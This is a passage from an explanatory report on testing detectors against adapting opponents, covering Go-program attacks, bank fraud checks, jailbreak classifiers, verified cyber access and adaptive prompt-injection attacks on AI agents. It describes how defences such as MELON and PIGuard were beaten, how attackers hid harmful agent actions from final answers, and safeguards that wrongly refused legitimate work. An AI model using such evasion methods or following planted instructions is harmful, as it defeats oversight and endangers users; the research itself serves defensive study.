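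- **A different network.** They trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's can.

The first two defences worked well against attackers that KataGo had already met. With extra positions, it never lost to the original one. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program:

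| Defence | New attacker | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra positions, December 2023** | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| **Extra positions, December 2023** | Loop | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| **Extra positions, May 2024** | Larger loop | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| **Repeated rounds** | Loop, from the last round | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| **Repeated rounds** | Loop, trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
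| **Different network** | Loop | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 27% figure comes from the team's own summary, *Beyond the Board*. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder. After the repeated rounds, the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more deeply. But training that attacker had used less than 5% of the defender's computation, and most of the successful attacks were still variants of the loop, which an amateur can easily learn to avoid. KataGo had trained on many examples of loops without learning to handle them in general. The result with the different network suggests that KataGo's original type of network was not the cause. The researchers suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share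 its weaknesses.

A Go program should be easier to defend than a fraud detector, because the rules limit the opponent to legal moves and there are no honest customers to inconvenience. But the attackers in the KataGo experiments had a large advantage over a card thief. They could run KataGo's network as often as they liked, while a thief may lose a card with each failed attempt. Their position was closer to that of a malware author who owns a copy of the scanner.

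Later work has reduced the weakness but hasn't shown that it is gone. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined both types of network in one Go program. Starting from 24 openings that already contained a loop, the original attacker won 24% of games against this program and 70% against a similar program without the combination. They didn't train a new attacker against it, and KataGo's defended versions had also done well until someone trained a new attacker against them. In March and April 2026, the KataGo project released strong new networks from an outside contributor supported by the company ZhiziGo, so the win rates above describe older versions.

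Training against varied opponents may also remedy the blind spots of self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that fighting-game programs trained this way were harder to exploit than a program trained without such opponents. A newly trained attacker still learned to beat each of these programs more than half the time, and human players could win fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

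## Layers of checks, delays and human review

Even a detector trained to resist disguises will miss some of them, so designers often run several checks on the same case. A bank might score a payment with a fraud model, check whether the customer is using her usual phone, and look up the receiving account in a list of accounts linked to earlier frauds. The benefit of the extra checks depends mainly on how often they catch cases the first one misses.

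### When checks fail together

Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a fraud gets past all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that an honest payment sets off none of them is 0.99³, or 97%, so a bank that blocks a payment after any flag blocks about 3% of honest payments. It can block fewer by requiring more flags:

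| Flags needed to block | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 0.1% | 3% |
| **Two** | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| **Three** | 27% | 0.0001% |

The low miss rate disappears if one disguise works against every check. If the same 10% of frauds get past all three, the bank misses 10%, just as it would with a single check. If only half of each check's misses come from a disguise that beats all three, the combined miss rate is still about 5%, and a fourth check with the same weakness would barely lower it. These figures assume that thieves use the disguise as rarely as before. Once they learn that it works, they will use it for most of their frauds, and the miss rate could approach 100%.

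Adding a check that relies on different evidence helps more than adding another of the same kind. A simple limit can also help, because it works without recognising the opponent. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) describes a network that prioritises traffic from AI agents, which other senders can try to imitate. In one test, its classifier accepted 31 of 86 imitations (36%). The design also caps the rate of priority traffic, which limits the damage from imitations that get through. A bank's daily transfer limit works the same way, since a thief who has fooled every detector still can't take more than the limit.

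### Between allowing and refusing a payment

A bank can respond to a flagged payment without refusing it, by asking the customer to confirm it in an app, holding it for a day, limiting the amount or passing the case to a member of staff. These responses are less trouble for an honest customer than a refusal, so the bank can use them at a lower probability of fraud.

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs the bank £500 and refusing an honest one does £50 of harm. Asking for confirmation costs £1 of time and stops 60% of frauds. If p is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, the expected costs are:

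- allowing the payment: 500p
- asking for confirmation: 1 + 200p
- refusing it: 50(1 − p)

If the bank can only allow or refuse a payment, it should refuse when the probability of fraud is above 9.1%. If it can also ask the customer for confirmation, it should ask when the probability is between 0.33% and 19.6%, and refuse only above that range. The bank would then ask a customer to confirm a payment with a 12% chance of being fraudulent instead of refusing it. It would also get some protection against payments with a 5% chance of fraud, which it would otherwise have allowed.

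Thieves can make confirmation less useful by learning to pass it. If it stops only 20% of frauds, it is the best choice only when the probability of fraud is between 1% and 10.9%.

Milder responses, such as delays, matter most when harmful cases are rare. According to UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, one in 10,188 transfers through Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, involved a scam in 2021. A detector that caught 80% of those scams with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 127 legitimate payments for each scam it caught. Delaying that many payments is much easier to justify than refusing them.

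The right response also depends on the kind of fraud. Extra authentication stops a thief who has a customer's password but not her phone. It does little against an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which a fraudster persuades the real customer to send the money, because she can pass every identity check. A delay gives her time to talk to a relative, but it also gives the scammer time to reassure her. A limit on the amount reduces the loss in both cases, but it also holds up legitimate large payments, such as for a car.

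### Do delays and warnings work?

The main recent evidence from Britain covers banks' fraud controls as a whole. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse eligible victims of APP scams up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that receives the money pays half. Both banks therefore have a financial reason to prevent losses that customers would otherwise have borne. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found that banks strengthened their controls. In the first year, the value of scams was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. The rules cost banks an extra £44–56 million a year.

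The rules applied to every bank at once, so the evaluation had no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms with the highest earlier rates, which the evaluation cited as evidence that the rules worked. But unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rules didn't cover, and victims of long-running investment scams may not have reported them yet. The evaluation also cannot separate the effect of delays or warnings from that of better detection.

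Surveys can show what people think of these measures, but not how well they work. The Paypers reports that in a survey for the fraud-prevention company Tunic Pay, only 33% of UK adults said they read fraud warnings before paying. Three quarters thought delaying payments for up to 72 hours was ineffective, but even they might reconsider a payment during a delay.

Researchers from the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin registered a more direct test, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*. They planned to show people general tips, tips about a particular scam or a visual warning just before they confirmed a payment in a simulated banking app. The experiment can isolate the effect of a warning, but participants have no scammer on the phone telling them to ignore it.

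### A view across many banks

Criminals often launder stolen money through accounts at several banks. Each bank sees only the transfers into and out of its own customers' accounts. The operator of the payment system sees transfers between all the banks but knows much less about each customer. In Project Hertha, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, tested whether combining the two views would reveal more laundering.

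The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, published in June 2025, describes a test of models for detecting money laundering. The test used a simulated year of payments, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. About 1% of the accounts took part in laundering schemes, which followed ten patterns. The models trained on examples of seven patterns and had to recognise the other three without having seen examples. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest, so a model that found more illicit accounts also raised fewer false alarms.

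| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar patterns** | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| **Unfamiliar patterns** | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| **All patterns** | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The payment system found less than the banks did, but its scores helped them, especially with unfamiliar patterns. The scores were most useful for schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and less useful for those that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. The banks did best when they fed the payment system's score into their own models, because a model can learn from past cases when that score is reliable. Taking the higher of the two scores worked less well.

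The project also tested a detector that looked for unusual behaviour without using examples of past crime. In the payment system's data, it found 5% of the accounts involved in unfamiliar criminal patterns, while a model trained on other criminal patterns found 31%. More than nine in ten of the accounts the detector flagged were innocent. Most unusual behaviour is harmless, so a detector needs labelled cases of crime even to find crimes that differ from them.

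These results all depend on synthetic data. Generative models trained on anonymised bank records produced realistic ordinary payments, but experts had to design the laundering schemes. All three "unfamiliar" patterns shared warning signs with patterns in the training data, such as large cash deposits or unusually large transactions, and a real gang's new method might share fewer. The simulation left out business accounts, and the simulated criminals did not respond to the detector. The comparison between the three arrangements is therefore more informative than the 49% figure. The BIS Innovation Hub concluded after an earlier project on laundering that real-world tests were essential.

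### What a human reviewer adds

Banks usually pass flagged accounts to investigators, so the threshold for flagging depends partly on how many accounts the investigators can review. In Project Hertha, when the payment system flagged the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% were innocent. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts were innocent, so investigators would have had to clear nearly three innocent accounts for each illicit one they found.

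Adding checks also adds work. Suppose the bank with three independent checks handles a million payments a day and sends flagged payments to staff instead of blocking them. If staff review every payment with at least one flag, they receive about 30,000 honest payments a day. At five minutes each, these take 2,500 hours, or the full working day of more than 300 people. If staff review only payments with at least two flags, three people can do the work, but the checks miss 28 times as many frauds. A bank that can't hire enough people has to choose between missing more frauds and overloading its staff, which attackers could make worse by sending many decoys.

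Human review works best as an extra layer if people make different mistakes from the software, as they sometimes do. In the phishing experiment by Yuan and colleagues, people were better at recognising pages that had evaded a commercial detector than at recognising ordinary phishing pages.

Software can leave human reviewers with the hardest cases. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) examines a system that checks passport applications for identity fraud. The system searches a large database for faces similar to the applicant's, and a person decides whether any of them show the same person. Participants made mistakes in more than half of the tests with adult faces. Passport officers who routinely used the system did no better than students, though specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Because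 the software has removed the faces that look different, the reviewer has to choose among close lookalikes. Police officers who check the results of a face search have the same problem.

Reviewers also defer to the AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays by how likely they were to show cancer. Each X-ray came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

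Nobody in that experiment was trying to deceive the radiologists, but a fraudster could exploit the same tendency. If his disguise lowers the detector's score, a reviewer who sees that score is more likely to approve the case. A bank can hide the score until the reviewer has made a first judgement, but then the reviewer can't use it to get through easy cases quickly.

A fraudster may also deceive the reviewer directly. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. The participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another group received training and feedback and reached 59%. Having a person look at an applicant's photograph therefore adds very little protection against a synthetic face, even if the reviewer isn't rushed. The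 reviewer needs other evidence, such as a document number that matches the issuer's records.

### Classifiers that guard AI models

AI companies use layered detectors against people who want their models to help with crimes or weapons. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence against them from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first layer is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. An input classifier also scores each request, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trains both classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution. Staff can respond to a new threat by changing the list and generating more examples.

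Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of prompts from people paid to look for jailbreaks. About 16% of these prompts got a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. Training the model to refuse lowered this to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers. However, the testers were trying to beat the complete system, and someone who faced only the input classifier could have concentrated on it, so the 2% probably understates how often attacks would succeed against a single classifier.

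The version that those testers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unusable. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Running the model with it took 23.7% more computation.

Part of that improvement came from covering fewer topics. The early version guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the improved one guarded only against chemical weapons. With the broader list, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. False alarms also affected some honest users more than others. The classifiers for chemical weapons wrongly refused 26% of a set of difficult chemistry questions, so an average over all users greatly understates how often chemists are wrongly refused.

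Anthropic's next system used much less computing power and raised far fewer false alarms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that it flagged 0.05% of real exchanges in a trial that blocked nothing. They began with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This classifier resisted attacks better than the earlier pair but used about 50% more computing power.

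The researchers reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger one, which uses roughly three times as much compute per exchange. If the small classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, checking 100 exchanges takes 100 + 30 = 130 units, instead of 300 with the large classifier alone. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check, not a refusal. But an attack that it misses never reaches the larger classifier, so the researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

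The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes almost no extra computation because it only computes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. The second stage combines another probe with an ordinary classifier, because the two seem to detect different signs of misuse. The whole system uses one-fortieth of the computation of the single classifier the researchers began with. If the earlier pair added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the single classifier would add about 36% and the final system about 0.9%. These percentages are rough estimates because the underlying models also changed, and Anthropic's own staff made all the measurements.

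### When safeguards block defenders

In cybersecurity, a defender and a criminal may send exactly the same request. A company that has repaired a flaw in its software may want a working attack to test the repair, and a criminal may want the same attack to use against companies that haven't repaired the flaw yet. No classifier that sees only the request can tell the two apart.

AI companies have accepted many false alarms as a result. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models sometimes refused legitimate requests.

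Both companies now offer verified access, which relaxes the safeguards for users who have proved their identity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for a demonstration attack on a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refused it by default but answered it for a verified defender. Running such an attack against a live system required a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and stricter verification.

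Anthropic introduced three levels of access in October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test, and Specialized Access covers critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic tested the safeguards by having its model Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each. The table's results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), except the figure for a model without safeguards, which comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

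| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **No verified access** | 50 of 50 | 0% |
| **Defense** | 46 of 50 | 8% |
| **Red Team** | 0 of 50 | 68% |
| **No safeguards** | None | 67.6% |

The safeguards clearly distinguish between the levels. But all the tasks were attack operations, so the test doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate defensive work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted tasks.

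The test also can't measure how well verification keeps criminals out. At the Red Team level, the model succeeded about as often as it did with no safeguards, so protection depends heavily on who gets access. A criminal might steal a verified account or set up a company that looks genuine. Anthropic therefore checks identity documents and business registrations, and may ask for a live selfie. Red teams must also use phishing-resistant logins and run background checks on their staff. Anthropic generally keeps data on how members use the models to look for misuse, and it forbids some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, at every level.

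These checks delay honest defenders and exclude some of them. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand has slowed the longer reviews. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most powerful tools. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. An independent tester can apply only for Defense Access, even if a client has authorised a simulated attack.

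## Testing against an opponent who adapts

The people Anthropic paid to look for jailbreaks could change a prompt after every refusal and try again. Most published figures for detectors come from an easier test, in which the designers run the system once on a fixed set of labelled cases and count its errors.

### What a fixed test set measures

The harmful cases in a fixed collection come from people who were trying to evade an earlier detector, or who weren't trying to evade one at all. A spammer who wrote a message in 2024 could not have disguised it to get past a filter that appeared in 2026. Time-ordered testing keeps future cases out of the training data, but the people behind the test cases still had no chance to adapt to the new detector. A good result therefore shows only that the detector recognises methods its opponents used before it appeared.

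Tests of prompt injection went out of date within about a year. AgentDojo, a public test collection from 2024, plants instructions in the material that an AI agent reads while it works. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks with fixed wording had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that resisting fixed attacks is little evidence that a model can resist adaptive ones. In its tests on GPT-5 Mini with no separate defence, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded, but a program that rewrote the planted text after each failure succeeded in 75% of cases.

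### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence has to be tested against adaptive attacks, whose designers know how the defence works. Auguste Kerckhoffs applied the same rule to military ciphers in 1883, arguing that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design.

Researchers in image recognition have repeatedly found that defences fail against attacks adapted to them. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting altered pictures. A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, which left the weak spots in place. Attacks that worked around the missing gradients beat six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. By 2020 many designers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing, but Tramèr, Carlini and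 colleagues still broke thirteen such defences.

Designers have usually fixed every weakness they could think of, so their failure to break their own defence is weak evidence that it is robust. Nasr and colleagues still advise designers to spend time attacking their own work by hand, because designers know it best, and then to publish it in a form that makes it easy for others to try to break.

### Twelve defences for language models

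Nasr and colleagues applied the rule to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack reached 96%.

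The table shows some results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program could make up to 800 attempts per case, and the median covers only the cases in which it succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| **Spotlighting** | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
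| **Model Armor** | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| **MELON** | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| **PIGuard** | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Spotlighting marks outside material so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Model Armor and PIGuard are classifiers that screen text for attacks. MELON runs the task a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action again, since the instruction for that action must have come from the material the agent read.

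PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Its robustness came partly from blocking legitimate work, which the attack results alone would not have shown.

An attack can succeed more often when the attacker has information about the defence. In a test of the MELON defence on a different model, the attacking program succeeded in 76% of cases when it had not been told that MELON was there. When the researchers gave it a full description of MELON, it learned to write instructions that applied only during the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

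As a group, people were better attackers than the program. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with cash prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both people and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each case while the program had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, only the best, who succeeded in 75%, beat the program.

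The result doesn't mean that every defence fails. The researchers left out designs in which the agent fixes its whole plan before it reads any outside material, because planted text could not have changed the plan in most of the test cases. Such designs suit only tasks whose steps can be planned in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found another exception when it tested nine arrangements for keeping secrets from an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But it is much easier to block a known secret than to recognise a new kind of fraud.

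### Stronger attackers in 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To win, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

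An attacker can keep trying even if each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, 150 of them would give the attacker a 53% chance of at least one success, so evaluators should always report the number of attempts alongside the success rate per attempt.

Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from these contests succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That test replays old attacks on new models, so it has become a fixed test set too. Gray Swan now repeats the contest with new cases, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

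Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether the newest models were safe or had only withstood the available attacks. They wrote 100 cases in which planted text had to make an agent take one specific action unrelated to its task, such as recording a patient's vital signs while booking a tutor. The attackers were 16 AI agents in eight teams. They shared notes, could look up one another's best attempts, and could make 20 attempts each, or 320 in all. The table shows the share of cases in which the defending model resisted the attack.

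| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| **Kimi K3** | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have appeared completely robust if it had been tested only against the weaker attacker. Its robustness fell to 66% against a stronger attacker with twice as many attempts.

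The test favored the attacker in some ways. The agents received a score showing how close each attempt had come, which a real attacker would rarely get. The planted instructions were also harmless, so a model that would refuse to send a stranger someone's passwords might still follow them. The researchers had also switched off the separate safety filters that normally protect Gemini, so the figures are for the models alone rather than the products people use.

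### Errors in ordinary tests

A test with faulty data is unreliable even if it includes an adaptive attack. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper.

One error is to choose the detector's threshold on the test data, which can make its results look better than they would on new data. Another is to let the detector learn a coincidence in the data. If most of the recorded attacks on a network came from one region, the detector may learn to recognise that region's addresses instead of the attacks. An opponent could then evade it by attacking from somewhere else. Arp and colleagues found this second kind of error in a fifth of the papers they reviewed.

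Researchers also tend to remove cases with uncertain labels. This is reasonable in training data, but in a test it understates the opponent's skill, because experts often disagree about the best-disguised attacks.

Some papers chose an unsuitable performance measure or compared a complicated method only with other complicated methods. Arp and colleagues recommend including a simple method in every comparison, since it sometimes performs just as well. They surveyed papers from the decade before 2020, and practice may have improved since. But most of these errors raise the measured performance, so researchers have little incentive to look for them.

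### Do worst-case tests assume too much?

Some researchers make the opposite complaint, that tests give the attacker knowledge and resources few criminals have. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

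*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* makes a similar case about network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see a detector's gradients, and its owner has no reason to let them test inputs on it, so expensive protection against gradient attacks may bring little benefit. Organisers of adaptive tests accept part of this argument. Dziemian and colleagues say that their participants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so their results do not show how often real attacks would succeed.

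The two kinds of test measure different things. Nasr and colleagues test whether a defence can be broken at all, and they put no tight limit on computing power. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. A bank deciding how much to spend wants an estimate of what its likely opponents will steal next year, which a worst-case test doesn't provide.

A worst-case test suits a designer who claims that a method is robust, or a product that opponents can study in private, as malware authors can. It also suits systems for which one successful attack would be a disaster, and systems that thousands of organisations share, since somebody is likely to pay for the research that finds the weakness. A test with a realistic budget suits a system whose owner can limit attempts and repair the damage, such as a payment filter. This second test needs repeating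 because good attacks can quickly become easier to obtain. The weaker attacker in Google's experiment might have seemed a realistic choice until the stronger one became available.

### Attacking military vehicles in the field

Realistic tests of military systems have hardly begun. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. An enemy has neither advantage but can combine methods that academics usually study separately. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to find out what such an enemy could do by attacking the US military's own AI systems.

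The programme's red team can use physical objects, electronic warfare and computer intrusion, as well as attacks calculated for the model. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the links that carry the data.

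Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two exercises:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle** | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| **Sensors** | Ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar, laser range-finders and a measure of vegetation | Ordinary camera, sometimes a thermal one |
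| **Red team's aim** | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four field tests, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each test takes at least seven days. The red team will work with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, which presumably means almost no access. Comparing the four should show how much protection the military gets from keeping a design secret. The red team must also deal with several sensors at once, and the tests will examine how easily the other side notices an attack.

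Bastian scores the red team with one formula:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, expressed on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, P is 0.5 and R is 2.5. If a later attack takes as long and costs as much but cuts the speed to a quarter of normal, R rises to about 3.2, a 26% improvement. The programme aims for a 40% improvement by the last test of each exercise.

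The formula rightly counts the attacker's costs, which most academic tests ignore. But the three figures are more useful separately, because a cheap attack that slows a vehicle slightly can get the same score as an expensive one that stops it, and a commander would want to know which one he faces.

SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a contract for BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026, and in May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. The plan allows four months of preparation, so if the programme began in February, the first exercise should end in early 2027. No results had been published by November 2026, and perhaps none will be, because the field tests require a security clearance and DARPA must approve anything the participants publish. The programme does not include strengthening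 the vehicles, although the red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds.

### What a test report should contain

A buyer can't judge a claim of robustness without knowing what the testers tried. A useful report would contain at least these items:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| **Opponent's knowledge** | What the testers knew about the design, the training data and the defence, and whether they saw scores or only decisions |
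| **Opponent's budget** | The number of attempts, the computing power, the hours of skilled work and the money they could spend |
| **Attempts to first success** | How many attempts each case took, including the cases the testers never broke |
| **False alarm rate** | The rate at the same threshold the testers attacked |
| **Time to notice** | The time from the first successful attack until the owner realised that something was wrong |
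| **Time to recover** | The time from then until the same attack stopped working |

It is easy to leave unbroken cases out of the third item. When Nasr and colleagues attacked GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard in front of it, they succeeded in 49% of cases, and the median number of attempts in those cases was 82. Across all cases, the median would have been above 800, the most attempts they allowed. Reporting the share of cases that remain unbroken after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts avoids this problem.

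The two times depend on the staff as much as on the detector, so a laboratory test can't measure them. The red team has to attack the working system without warning the people who monitor it, using test accounts and limiting the possible damage. Once the staff think they have fixed the problem, the red team should try the same attack again and then look for a new one, as researchers did with KataGo.

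Few organisations publish such figures. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to take measures against evasion, and a regulator could check these items.

### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose a small bank is choosing between two fraud detectors. It tests both on last month's 100,000 payments, of which 200 were fraudulent. Each makes 200 errors, so both are 99.8% accurate. The bank then hires a red team, which sees only whether each payment passes.

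| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| **Frauds missed** | 40 | 100 |
| **Honest payments flagged** | 160 (0.16%) | 100 (0.10%) |
| **Attempts until the red team finds a trick that works** | 12 | 140 |
| **Share of payments that pass with the trick** | 90% | 60% |
| **Time to notice** | 10 days | 2 days |
| **Time to recover** | 14 days | 1 day |

System A looks better on last month's data if missed fraud is the main concern. System B relies more on customers' payment histories, which a thief can't see. Its owner also checks some payments at random and can add a simple rule within a day.

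A real thief now finds the same trick and makes ten payments of €100 a day, each with a new stolen card that costs him €20. Against A, the trick works for 24 days and he takes €21,600. He spends €4,800 on cards for these payments and €240 on his earlier attempts, so he makes a profit of about €16,600. Against B, the trick works for three days and he takes €1,800. His cards cost €600 and his earlier attempts cost €2,800, so he loses €1,600 and has no reason to attack that bank again.

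The choice between A and B depends on how often adaptive thieves appear. If ordinary frauds also average €100, B misses €6,000 more in ordinary fraud each month than A does. But each adaptive thief takes €19,800 more from a bank that uses A. Leaving false alarms aside, B is therefore cheaper if such a thief appears more often than about once every three months. The bank can estimate that frequency from its own records if it detects these thieves.
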